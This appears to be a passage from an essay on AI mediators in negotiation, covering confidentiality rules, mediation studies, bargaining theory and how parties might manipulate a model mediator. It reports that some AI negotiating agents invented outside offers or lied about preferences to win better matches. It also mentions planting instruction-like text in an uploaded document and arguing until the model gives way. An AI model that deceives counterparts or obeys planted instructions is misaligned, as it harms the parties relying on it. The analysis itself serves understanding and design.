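|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to protect her | "No" | "No" | 50% if he knows the practice, 0% if he believes the reply |
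| Hint | "You might be surprised" | "I wouldn't count on it" | Close to 100% or 0% |
| Refuse only when the truth would hurt her | "I can't say" | "No" | 100% after "I can't say" |
| Refuse whatever the truth is | "I never answer that" | "I never answer that" | 50% |

If a mediator answers "no" whenever that is true, perhaps to save time, the other side can infer "yes" whenever it declines to answer. Answering "no" only some of the time still reveals information. If Ana is equally likely to accept or refuse, and the mediator says "no" in half the cases where she would refuse and otherwise declines to answer, then each time it declines, the chance that she would accept rises from one-half to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds.

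Refusing whatever the truth is avoids both the lie and the leak. The US Navy has long used a similar rule when it neither confirms nor denies that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, whether or not there are any on board. The mediator should announce the rule before either caucus, so that Ben doesn't read anything into the refusal, and could then say:

> I never say if the other side would accept a price, whether the answer is yes or no. I can take 7,000 to her as your offer, or ask you both to vote on it privately.

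This has two drawbacks. Ben may waste an hour on prices Ana would never consider, and making an offer shows her that he would pay that much. The private vote reduces the second problem. If Ana wants Ben to know she would take 7,000, she can tell the mediator to present it as her own offer. The mediator is then passing on her message, so it needs no exception to the rule.

### Whether a model needs a stricter rule

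A human mediator who tells Ben a kind lie affects one sale, but a model with the same habit might tell that lie in 400 of every 1,000 sales. If each of those buyers believed the false "no" and raised his offer by 500, the lies would move 200,000 from buyers to sellers. A dealer who used the service 200 times a year would eventually notice that sellers often accepted prices the mediator had ruled out, and would stop believing it. The cost would then fall mainly on people like Ben, who use the service once.

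Bluffing is also harder to excuse at scale. A human mediator may exaggerate at the end of a long day because a deal is slipping away, but an operator that allows its model to bluff makes that choice in advance, probably in writing, for strangers whose circumstances it doesn't know.

An AI mediator can protect Ana's secret and keep the talks going without misleading Ben. It can refuse to answer, carry an offer, hold a private vote or suggest a different term. These options weaken the objection that a stricter rule could make AI mediators less effective. The objection is that if a small bluff sometimes saves a good deal, banning bluffs only for machines gives a worse mediator to people who can't afford a human one.

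Ben has the same reasons to object to a lie whether a human or a model tells it, so the ban on false statements should be the same for both. But a model should be held to a stricter standard of consistency. A tired human will find it hard to refuse in the same tone every time, whatever the truth is, and Ben may learn something about Ana's limit from a pause before "I can't say". A model's operator can set a fixed wording and delay for refusals, then check that they stay the same under pressure. The operator could reuse the leak test that varies Ana's limit, with limits on either side of 7,000 and a simulated Ben who asks about that price in several ways.

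## How mediation changes the outcome, and for whom

A mediator can keep every secret and never say anything false, yet leave Ana and Ben no better off than if they had talked alone. To find out whether mediation helps, researchers have to compare what people get with and without it, or at least with different kinds of mediation. They have studied human mediators this way for decades, but have only recently begun to test language models.

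### What mediators did in Maryland's courts

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from people waiting for a trial. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) covers 116 Maryland cases, mostly contract disputes, in which both parties had come to court and agreed to try to settle that day. Most had a mediator, though some had a settlement conference, a similar process run by a lawyer. Observers in the sessions sorted the mediator's remarks into categories, such as asking for a solution or giving an opinion, and calculated the share in each. Most of the 269 participants, who included supporters the parties had brought, answered surveys before and after the session. Researchers reached 114 of them by phone a few months later and checked the court records after a year.

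The parties reached agreement in 57 cases, just under half. The more of a session people spent in caucus, the more they felt that the mediator had controlled the outcome, pressured them into solutions and kept issues from coming out. They were also less satisfied and felt more powerless. Someone in their case was more likely to return to court within a year to enforce the outcome.

At face value, spending an extra tenth of the session in caucus multiplied the odds of a return to court by about 1.8, but the data fit anything from a small effect (about 1.1) to a large one (about 2.8). Caucus took up only 8 percent of the average session, so the estimate probably depends on a minority of cases that used it heavily.

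Caucus time had no statistically significant effect on whether people reached agreement, though it may still have had one. Spending an extra tenth of the session in caucus was associated with odds of agreement about a quarter lower, but the plausible range runs from odds about half as high to odds slightly higher.

Eliciting the parties' own solutions was the only one of the mediators' strategies significantly linked to more agreements. The mediator asked for suggestions, summarized them, and asked each person how those suggestions might work. People whose mediators did more of this also felt more in control of the outcome, and their cases returned to court less often.

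But the researchers partly built the link with agreement into their measure. Summarizing solutions counted most heavily towards this strategy, which included summing up what the parties had already agreed and giving them a written agreement. A mediator can do that only if there is an agreement, so a case that settled for any reason would tend to score higher. The link with fewer returns to court is harder to explain away, because that analysis accounted for whether the parties had agreed.

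Mediators who gave opinions and proposed their own solutions made no significant difference on the day of the mediation. But months later, their parties were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to recommend the process, though this result comes from only 87 people.

No one assigned these strategies at random. A mediator may separate the parties because they can't stand each other, and such people may be unhappy and end up back in court whatever the mediator does. The researchers adjusted for signs of hostility, such as insults during the session and earlier calls to the police, and concluded that caucusing itself "produced these negative outcomes". That conclusion is too strong, because their analysis of returns to court used 21 variables for 97 cases and couldn't adjust for tension that the mediator sensed but the observers had no category for. The researchers also recorded what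 mediators did, but not how well they did it.

The finding still matters for AI mediators because services such as Adri use separate chats to learn what each side wants. If time apart does harm by itself, better wording won't fix the problem with these designs.

### Forty-seven studies and the problem of cause

Wissler (2017), in *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*, reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association. They covered divorces, labour disputes, small claims and much else, and none of the seven kinds of mediator action in the review had the same effect throughout. For most combinations of an action and an outcome, at least as many studies found no effect as found one. Some patterns do stand out:

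| What the mediator did | Settlement | Parties' relationships and views |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed or directed the parties | Usually more or no change, sometimes less | Almost always no change or worse |
| Recommended terms or gave opinions | Usually more or no change | Mixed |
| Asked the parties for solutions | Usually more | No change or better |
| Held caucuses during mediation | Usually more in labour disputes, no change in others | Usually no change or worse |
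| Held caucuses beforehand to build trust | More | Less conflict afterwards |
| Held caucuses beforehand to push proposals | No change or less | No change or more conflict |

The review supports the Maryland study's case for asking the parties. It also found that more caucus time was associated with more enforcement actions, but that finding probably comes from the Maryland study itself, so it may not be independent confirmation.

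The rows on early caucuses suggest that the purpose of a private meeting matters more than its privacy. A model may do some good if it uses Ana's first interview to hear her out, but may make things worse if it uses the interview to persuade her to accept a price. All 47 studies examined in-person meetings, however, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to a text chat.

Wissler is careful about causal claims. For example, in a 1992 study of community mediation by Zubek and colleagues, parties settled less often when the mediator pressed them harder. They thought the cause was stubborn parties, who drove mediators to press harder and were also less likely to settle, rather than the pressure itself.

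An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning cases at random to mediators who press and mediators who don't. This is difficult with people, because a mediator has to respond to what the parties say and can't simply follow a script. It is easier with a language model, because an operator can add the instruction "do not propose terms until both parties have suggested some" to a random half of its cases and change nothing else. The conversations would still differ, but the operator could attribute the difference in results to the instruction.

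### An AI mediator, a novice and no mediator

Hale and Gratch ran a randomized experiment that compared mediators rather than techniques. They recruited 164 people online to play the seller in the dispute over the basketball jersey, against a buyer played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each seller had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were 50 other people recruited online and given a page of instructions.

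| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |

The AI had the lowest rate of failure, but differences this large would turn up about half the time even if the mediator made no difference (p = .53). The 11-point gap between the AI and the novices has a margin of error of about 19 points. An experiment would need roughly 340 disputes in each group to reliably detect a true 11-point gap.

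The AI mediator calmed people down better than the novices did. Another model rated the emotion in each of the sellers' messages from zero to one, and negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after the novices' messages. For disputes without a mediator, the researchers used a model to mark where it would have stepped in, and negative emotion did not fall at those points either.

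The ratings correlated moderately with human judgments of anger (0.58) but hardly at all with judgments of sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), and the researchers combined all three emotions, so the safest conclusion is that the sellers sounded less angry. Less anger isn't always better. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encouraged people to express their emotions freely, and a party who has been cheated may need to say so before discussing terms.

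The researchers also tested whether the AI helped people find joint gains. They first measured how much room each dispute had for trade-offs by comparing how the two sides had spread their 100 points. The score, one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, is zero when both sides care about the issues in the same proportions and rises towards one as their priorities diverge. The buyer had put 16 points on getting the seller's review removed, 13 on an apology, and the rest on the refund and its own review. If this buyer faced a seller with average preferences, the score would be only about 0.08, because both care most about the refund. It would be about 0.59 if the seller put 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and ten on each other issue.

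As the score rose, the two sides' combined points rose more with the AI than with the novices, though this result was marginal (p = .056, just above the usual .05 threshold). The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI was better than no mediator. It also gave both sides zero points whenever one walked away, so the AI could have raised the average by getting more pairs to reach an agreement, without making the agreements better.

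The mediators differed more clearly in what they wrote. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the novices. One novice told the parties that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises". The AI typically offered two complete packages, such as an apology in return for store credit and a removed review, or a full refund if the buyer sent the jersey back and paid for shipping. The average AI message also fitted about three of the researchers' categories, compared with one for the novices, which may explain part of the gap in trade-off suggestions.

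Trade-offs like these probably help strangers get through a short chat. But drafting packages is close to what the Maryland researchers called offering solutions, and people were less satisfied months after mediators did that. The two findings are compatible because Hale and Gratch did not follow up with their sellers. A package from the mediator could well settle a dispute at first but feel like somebody else's idea months later. The AI might avoid this by asking both sides for suggestions before making its own.

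The comparison with novices is also a low bar, and it says little about whether a court should replace trained mediators.

### A revised deal that most pairs accepted

Yang and Nyarko tested a post-settlement settlement drafted by an AI. In January 2026 they recruited 344 people online and paired them up to negotiate the sale of a web domain between a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake and a small business owner who wanted it. In half of the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes and drafted a new agreement, which replaced the first only if both accepted it.

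Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one did, and in one pair neither did. The people who had dealt with the AI gave higher ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Statement | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
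| It is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The improvement in satisfaction was 0.74 points, with a margin of error of about 0.37.

The AI almost always kept the price the same, so it wasn't pleasing one side by taking money from the other. It added other terms to every draft. Most drafts said who would handle the transfer and pay its fees, and some included a guarantee about the domain or a promise of written documents. Only 20 of the 158 first agreements in the two halves of the experiment had any terms besides the price, and many of those only restated the price or who owned the domain.

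Yang and Nyarko conclude that the AI could routinely find Pareto improvements. The veto supports their conclusion, because both people could compare the two agreements side by side and either could keep the first one. When both choose the new deal under those conditions, it is probably because both expect to be at least as well off.

The deals might not have turned out as they expected, though. Nobody transferred a domain or lived with the new terms, and the researchers did not calculate what each deal was worth to each person. The participants also had reasons to like the draft that had little to do with its contents. Before negotiating, those in the AI half had read that the system looked for "win-win improvements". Everyone had also read that their bonus of up to $3 depended on the whole agreement, including terms other than the price, so they may have expected a longer contract to earn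 them more.

The ratings have a similar weakness, because the people without the AI had no comparable conversation. Three minutes of polite questions about what people want could raise their satisfaction even if the contract stayed the same. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and suggest giving the comparison group some other activity after the negotiation. The most informative activity would be an interview with the same AI that ended with the original deal. Yang and Nyarko also suggest using a case in which each term has a known value, so that researchers could count how many new deals left nobody worse off.

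The interviews give some reason to think the AI's drafts could be better. Public recognition, such as a mention on the buyer's website, came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more than any other subject, but only 29 of the 105 people with a codable view clearly wanted it. Assurances about who legally owned the domain came up in 19 interviews, and 16 of the 18 people with a codable view wanted them. In a three-minute interview, time spent on publicity leaves less time to discuss whether the seller owns the domain.

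The experiment is good evidence that people preferred the new contract when they saw it, but weaker evidence that it was worth more to them. The contract may also have been unusually easy to improve, since most pairs had agreed only on a number. A mediator would have less to add to a lease that two lawyers had already spent a week on.

### Why earlier systems helped so few pairs

Post-settlement settlement had a poor record before this. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 test by Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell, in which 14 pairs with an inefficient first deal reached the software's post-settlement stage. Six reopened the deal and three improved it. In a 2016 study of Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, 163 pairs reached an inefficient first deal in a negotiation over bicycle parts. Only 52 entered the post-settlement stage, and 21 reached a better deal.

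| System | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rangaswamy and Shell's software (1997) | 14 with an inefficient deal | 3 improved it (21%) |
| Inspire (2016) | 163 with an inefficient deal | 21 improved it (13%) |
| Yang and Nyarko's AI (2026) | 75 with any deal | 65 accepted a new one (87%) |

The 13 and 87 percent figures measure different things. Negotiators using the older systems were asked to give their preferences as numbers, so researchers could check a new deal against them. Yang and Nyarko counted a new deal whenever both people accepted it, which is an easier test, so some of the increase must come from that difference.

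Some of it is probably real. The older systems worked from preferences that people had stated before they negotiated, and Inspire didn't let them revise those preferences afterwards. People in the 1997 test said their preferences had changed during the negotiation, which made the software's suggestions unattractive. They also had to bargain with the other side again to get any improvement. On Inspire, only about half of the pairs who entered the post-settlement stage exchanged two or more messages. With a language model, people can say what they want now in ordinary conversation, and the model writes the draft, so they only have to read it and click.

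### Evidence from preparation and simulation

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* is unusual in comparing an AI with professional mediators. In the first of two small trials, 38 students talked for eight to ten minutes with either the AI or a professional to prepare to negotiate a dispute with two fictional roommates. Both groups came away with more trust in the mediator and more confidence that everyone could do well. The AI's average error in judging the students' preferences was about a third smaller than the professionals'.

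*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* reports that 37 percent of the AI's messages contained affirmation, about twice the professionals' rate. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI than before, and as less important after talking to a professional. People who care more about every issue are willing to concede less in a trade. In a second trial with 22 students, the AI had new instructions to affirm less and challenge vague answers. Affirmation fell to 17 percent, but the increase in trust was no longer statistically significant. A mediator that people like talking to may therefore not be the one that prepares them best.

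No negotiation followed in either trial, so the trials can't show whether preparation led to better deals. The AI was also instructed not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, but to admit it if asked. An operator serving people in the European Union couldn't omit this disclosure, and people might trust the system less once it told them.

With simulated parties, researchers can run whole negotiations cheaply. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, adapted six training exercises from Harvard, each with several parties and several topics. Language models played the parties. A generic AI mediator had simple instructions about when and how to speak, while a "social" one looked for misunderstandings, bad feeling and faulty reasoning before choosing a strategy. Another model scored how much the parties agreed. The table shows how far that score rose during the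 talks, out of 100:

| How the simulated parties behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, so the small gaps mean little. The social mediator seems to have helped most when the parties were competing. When the parties avoided conflict and began with the easy topics, results were worse with either mediator than with none. An AI mediator would need to learn when to keep quiet, because one that joins in whenever it sees a problem could interrupt people who would have reached the hard topics in their own time.

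Liu and colleagues also had a model grade each intervention for how well it addressed the problems in the conversation. The grades had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then grew faster. The researchers suggest that good mediation sometimes brings a disagreement into the open before it helps. They may be right, but the result is also a reason not to judge a mediator by how sensible its messages look.

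Several favourable results for AI mediators rely on that kind of judgment. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues showed 106 online recruits an unfinished dispute with two interventions, one by a language model and one by a human novice, without saying which was which. The recruits preferred the model's by 71 to 35. The disputes had taken place earlier, so neither intervention could affect them. In a second study, of 98 live disputes mediated by human novices, Hale and colleagues found better outcomes when the novice behaved more as a language model would have. This is more encouraging, but those novices may have done better for other reasons, such as being more patient.

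The approach goes back to 2024, when Tan and colleagues gave language models a set of written disputes and found that the models chose and worded interventions at least as well as human novices. The same year, Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, which Yang and Nyarko call the closest precedent for their own work. It collects private opinions from people who disagree about a political or social question and drafts a statement for the group. People preferred its statements to a human mediator's, and the groups moved towards agreement. But endorsing a statement is much easier than signing a contract. Ana and Ben could both endorse "the price should reflect the van's condition" and still be 1,000 apart on the price.

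### How the gains were divided

Very little of this research measured how much each side got. Wissler sorted the outcomes in the 47 studies into settlement and related results, the parties' relationships and opinions, and lawyers' opinions. A few studies measured how well an agreement met both parties' goals, but that measure combines both sides, so a mediator could raise it while one side did worse.

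In a study by Maryland's Administrative Office of the Courts, plaintiffs and defendants were about equally satisfied with the outcome after the researchers allowed for other differences between them. The study did not compare what each side won or gave up. It also offers little evidence about tenants who face a landlord's lawyer, because a lawyer attended only ten of the 116 sessions. People who shared a race with at least one mediator reported more mutual understanding and left with more confidence that they could speak up and make a difference. The researchers think this partly reflects the many sessions in Baltimore with Black participants and white mediators. A language model has no race, and it would be useful to know whether people who seldom get a mediator of their own race find that better or worse.

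In the jersey experiment's disputes with room for trade-offs, the AI's estimated advantage over the novices was 0.39 for the sellers (p = .04) and 0.27 for the buyer (p = .16), each with a standard error of about 0.19. Only the sellers' result was statistically significant, but the gap between the two estimates could easily be chance, so it does not show that the AI favoured sellers. The buyer was a language model with the same preferences every time, and human buyers might have bargained differently.

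The experiment scores a walkaway as zero for both sides, which hides a more important difference between them. Outside the experiment, a seller who walks away keeps the money, and his review of the buyer stays up. That outcome is worth about 55 points to the average seller. If he instead gives a full refund to get the buyer's review removed, and his own review stays up, he gets about 46 points. In the experiment, that deal would count as a gain of 46 over no deal, but by his own preferences it is about 9 points worse than walking away.

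The experiment's scores therefore don't distinguish such a deal from a Pareto improvement. Anyone testing an AI mediator should first work out what each party would keep if the talks failed.

Yang and Nyarko avoid part of this problem because their participants already had a deal to fall back on. The price almost never changed, so the division of the gains depended mostly on the new terms. These terms can burden one side, as when the seller has to spend time helping with the transfer or one side has to pay a fee. The researchers counted the drafts with such terms but did not report which side bore the burden. The two price cuts helped the buyers unless another term offset them. The researchers also combined buyers' and sellers' ratings and did not say which side refused in the nine pairs where only one accepted. Men and women accepted at almost the same rate, 93 and 92 percent.

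Measuring satisfaction can't fill this gap. Suppose sellers like Ana and buyers like Ben each gain 1,500 on average when they negotiate without a mediator. With one, the sellers gain 1,300 and the buyers 2,300. The total surplus per deal has grown by 600, but the sellers are 200 worse off on average. They may still be delighted with the process, because none of them knows what she would have got without the mediator.

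An experiment could test how mediation changes the outcome by giving human buyers and sellers known limits and a value for each term, then randomly assigning them an AI mediator, a trained human mediator or no mediator. It should report each side's average gain, counting what each side keeps when a negotiation fails. Half of the sellers should start without knowing the market price, as Ana did, to show whether the mediator helps people who know less than the other side or costs them money.

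## Whether one party can manipulate an AI mediator

Participants in such an experiment should also be free to lie to the mediator, because real parties are. Ben could try to get a better deal out of an AI mediator in four ways. He could misreport his limit or his interests. He could argue, plead and repeat himself until the model gives way. He could upload a document containing text that the model mistakes for an instruction from its operator. Or he could choose a mediator whose operator is already on his side.

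Human mediators also face lies, nagging and clients they want to keep. Only planted instructions are specific to software. All four are deliberate, whereas a swap test is meant to detect unintended bias, so an operator needs other ways to find them.

### Lying about a limit

Suppose the mediator again proposes the midpoint of the limits Ana and Ben report, which is 7,500 if both are honest. If Ben says 7,000 instead of 9,000, the price falls to 6,500 and he gains 1,000 at Ana's expense. Ana can do the same to him by reporting 8,000 instead of 6,000. But if they both lie, Ana's reported minimum of 8,000 is higher than Ben's reported maximum of 7,000, so there is no deal and they lose a surplus of 3,000.

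| | Ana reports 6,000 | Ana reports 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben reports 9,000 | 7,500: each gains 1,500 | 8,500: Ana gains 2,500, Ben 500 |
| Ben reports 7,000 | 6,500: Ana gains 500, Ben 2,500 | No deal |

Ben's best report depends on Ana's. If he expects her to claim 8,000, he does better by telling the truth and gaining 500 than by lying and getting nothing. Since he can't see her report, he has to weigh the chance of a better price against the risk of losing the van.

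*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) builds on a result by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, who worked out how far each side's price would depart from its true value. The seller and the buyer name prices simultaneously, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. Each knows their own value for the item, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, a seller with value *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼ and a buyer with value *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. They therefore trade only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least ¼.

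For the van, let 0 stand for 3,000 and 1 for 12,000. Ana then asks for 7,250 and Ben offers 7,750, so each exaggerates by 1,250 and they still trade at 7,500. But if Ben's limit had been 8,000, he would have offered about 7,083, which is less than Ana's ask, and they would have lost a deal with a surplus of 2,000. Over all possible pairs of limits, 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail this way. These deals have the smallest surpluses, so the parties still get 84 percent of the total surplus.

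### Why no rule removes the problem

A better rule might seem able to make honesty pay and still close every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that none can, under these conditions:

- One seller has a single indivisible item, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each knows their own value but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal may or may not exist.
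- Both care only about their average gain in money, not about risk.
- Taking part is voluntary, so each must expect at least to break even once they know their own value.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

Under those conditions, no procedure can both produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does and be incentive compatible, meaning that neither party gains by misreporting while the other is honest.

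The theorem also covers procedures in which people lie, because a mediator could do the lying for them. For the van, the mediator could take honest limits and add 2,500 to a third of their sum to get the price, but propose it only if Ben's limit is at least 2,250 above Ana's. With limits of 6,000 and 9,000, the price is 7,500 again. Ben has no reason to understate his limit. Lowering it by 300 would cut the price by only 100 and would raise the risk of no sale enough to cancel the benefit.

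Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary procedure produces a larger average surplus when values are spread evenly like this. But the rule would be very awkward for a mediator to follow. If Ana's limit is 6,000 and Ben's is 8,000, the mediator has to send them away without a deal, although it can see that both would gain from a price of 7,000. It can't honestly tell them that no deal is possible. And if they expect to keep negotiating without the mediator and agree anyway, Ben has less to lose by understating his limit, so the rule stops working.

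Relaxing the conditions offers some ways out. An outsider could pay people to be honest, but on the van's scale the subsidy would have to average at least 1,500 a case, as much as the whole average surplus. If everyone already knew that Ana would take 7,000 and Ben would pay 8,000, a fixed price of 7,500 would always work and nobody would need to report anything. Forcing people to take part could also help, but the process would no longer be mediation.

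### When a mediator helps at all

If Ben will lie to the mediator as readily as he would to Ana, the mediator may add nothing. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved a strong version of this for countries on the brink of war, and their example carries over to a sale. Suppose Ana names one price and Ben takes it or leaves it. She thinks his limit is equally likely to be 7,000 or 9,000. Asking 7,000 earns her 1,000 for certain, while asking 9,000 earns her 3,000 half the time, or 1,500 on average, so she asks 9,000 and loses the sale half the time. A buyer who can't go above 7,000 would like to tell her so, but a buyer whose limit is 9,000 would say the same to save 2,000, and she can't tell them apart.

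Now Ana and Ben negotiate through a mediator. If Ana lowers her price when the mediator says Ben is short of money, a buyer with 9,000 will tell the mediator he is short of money. If she ignores the mediator, Ben can safely be honest, but his honesty has no effect. According to Fey and Ramsay, this holds for any mediator, biased or not, and for any way of running the conversation, as long as the mediator's only information comes from the parties.

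They also reanalysed an earlier researcher's data on 688 disputes between states. Mediators who only passed information along, and had no source of their own, made no significant difference to whether a dispute ended. Robert Gates did have his own source in 1990, when he used American intelligence and war games to persuade India and Pakistan that neither would gain from a war. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) makes a similar argument that diplomats who know the country and the fighters well are harder to mislead.

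An AI mediator will seldom have intelligence like that. It can look up van prices, but so can Ben, and Fey and Ramsay don't count information that both sides could get for themselves. (It could still help Ana, who hasn't looked.)

Their result also assumes that people know their own interests. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti model a mediator who helps each party gradually discover the costs and benefits of settling. A mediator who gets Ben to think about a breakdown in March does something similar, and this can help Ben even if he isn't honest with anyone.

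Confidential mediation can also work when each side's secret affects what the other would get without a deal. The strength of one side's evidence, for example, changes what the other can expect in court, whereas Ana's offer from the dealer doesn't change what the van is worth to Ben. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani study secrets about strength in *Mediation and Peace* (2015). To see how their mediator works, suppose two business partners dispute 10,000, and going to court would cost them 2,000 in total. Two equally strong partners would each expect 4,000 from court. If one were strong and the other weak, the strong one would expect 6,000 and the weak one 2,000. Six in ten partners are weak. Without knowing the other's strength, a strong partner expects 5,200 from court on average, so she turns down an equal split of 5,000 each.

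The mediator hears both in private and follows a rule it has announced:

| What the partners report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 5,000 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 6,000 for the strong partner three times in four, otherwise 5,000 each |
| Both strong | Proposes 5,000 each three times in eight, otherwise quits |

A strong partner who is offered 5,000 can't tell whether her opponent is weak. Under these rules the chance is exactly one-half, so she expects 5,000 from court too and may as well accept. A weak partner who pretends to be strong might get 6,000, but might also end up in court against a strong opponent, and the expected gain and loss cancel out. Only a tenth of all disputes reach court. If the partners told each other their strength, a strong one would always demand 6,000 from a weak one. This would make bluffing more tempting, and about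 13 percent of disputes would have to end in court to deter it.

All of this requires a mediator who will quit. Hörner and colleagues concede that if the mediator can't commit to quitting, mediation may work no better than direct talks. A human mediator who has spent all day with two people will want to try once more. An AI mediator's operator could program the rule for quitting and let someone check that the model follows it, but an operator that earns a fee for each settlement would be tempted to remove the rule.

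### What a veto protects

The veto on a revised deal secures the 1,500 Ana gained at 7,500, but not her share of anything new.

Fast payment is worth 500 to Ana and costs Ben 100, while a warranty is worth 600 to Ben and costs Ana 200. If the mediator adjusts the price to split the new gains equally, it proposes 7,600 when both answer honestly, and each gains 400. If Ben says the warranty is worth only 300 to him, the mediator calculates a total gain of 500 and proposes 7,450. Ana then gains 250 and Ben 550. She will probably accept, since she is better off than before and can't tell that she would have gained 150 more if Ben had been honest.

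The veto also protects the first deal no matter how a party got it. If Ben bluffs Ana down to 6,800 in the first round, 6,800 becomes the baseline. Expecting a second round can make such bluffs more effective. Both parties lose the later gains if they don't reach a first deal, so the one who seems less worried about losing them can hold out for more.

Yang and Nyarko's experiment on the web domain shows little sign of this. People who knew that an AI would look for improvements put terms other than price in 12 of 75 first deals, compared with 8 of 83 among those without the AI, so they don't seem to have saved such terms for later. But they were strangers in a single short negotiation, whereas a landlord with 200 cases a year would have time to learn to hold terms back.

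### Whether people would lie to a model

No published experiment appears to have rewarded people for misleading a language-model mediator and measured what they gained. Yang and Nyarko incidentally collected data that could show who misled the model, because they gave each negotiator a confidential role sheet that the model never saw and that could be compared with the interviews. However, they coded the interviews for what people said they wanted, not for whether it was true.

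The closest simulation, *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), used language models to play both the parties and the mediator. Each party had a set style, such as competing or compromising, and letting parties change style during the talks helped prevent breakdowns. The simulation did not test lying, and even a party with a stubborn style may be honest.

A trial now under way, *An experiment on algorithmic mediation* (Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt, 2026), will measure sincerity directly. The researchers plan to have 240 people negotiate through an algorithm and another 240 bargain freely, for ten rounds each. Everyone has a backup option, and the researchers will record how far each person's demand exceeds it. If Ana's backup were 6,000 and she demanded 7,250, she would score 1,250. The trial, which runs until 31 March 2027, mainly concerns gender, so only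 some participants will see cues about their counterpart. The algorithm follows fixed rules and isn't a language model, so the results will show how much people exaggerate to a machine but not whether a chatbot would detect the exaggeration.

A party's own AI may also lie on its behalf. According to *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models acting as negotiators invented outside offers, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents report their preferences to a procedure that paired them up. Under a simple rule that rewarded lying, agents that could see everyone's preferences often lied and got better matches at others' expense, but under a more complicated rule their lies often left them worse off. So an assistant answering the mediator's questions for Ben may claim an offer he never had, and he may not know.

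### Making lies less profitable

An operator can reduce the reward for lying by making the price depend less on what people report. Suppose the mediator always proposes 7,500, the middle of the range, and the sale goes through if both sides accept. Ben's answer can't change the price, so he should accept whenever 7,500 is within his limit. This rule meets the strict standard that *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) sets for a broker: honesty is best whatever the other side reports, and nobody does worse by taking part.

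| Rule, with limits spread evenly from 3,000 to 12,000 | Share of the possible surplus | Is honesty best? |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, if everyone were honest | 100% | No |
| Midpoint, with the exaggeration we should expect | 84% | No |
| Fixed price of 7,500 | 75% | Always |

The fixed price loses another 9 percent of the possible surplus. That loss may be worth accepting when one side is much better at bluffing, because the 84 percent figure for the midpoint rule assumes that both sides exaggerate with equal skill. An honest tenant facing an experienced landlord would do badly under the midpoint rule. But somebody has to choose the fixed price, and few disputes have an obvious one.

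When people are negotiating several terms at once, an operator can ask them to rank packages rather than rate them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that adding up the strength of people's preferences may reward those who overstate them. Their Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups, combines predicted rankings instead. A ranking limits how much Ben can exaggerate, though he can still put a package he would happily sign at the bottom. Tessler and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to outliers, but that won't help here because with only two people, neither is the outlier.

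Their system weighed majority and minority views fairly at first, but gave the minority too much weight once people had written critiques of its draft. Nobody was trying to manipulate it in those experiments. But if an AI mediator reacted to criticism in the same way, Ben could gain by complaining about every draft, even the ones he liked.

The mediator can also check facts. If Ben says another seller has offered him a van for 7,000, it can ask him for the advertisement, and if he says Ana's gearbox is worn, it can ask both of them what they know. It should get his permission before raising with Ana anything he said in caucus. But only Ben knows that he would pay 9,000, and no document can prove it, so checking facts does almost nothing to protect Ana if he lies about his limit. Checking can also put the less organized party at a disadvantage, so the mediator should ask both for the same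 kind of proof and help whoever has trouble finding it.

### Arguing until the model gives way

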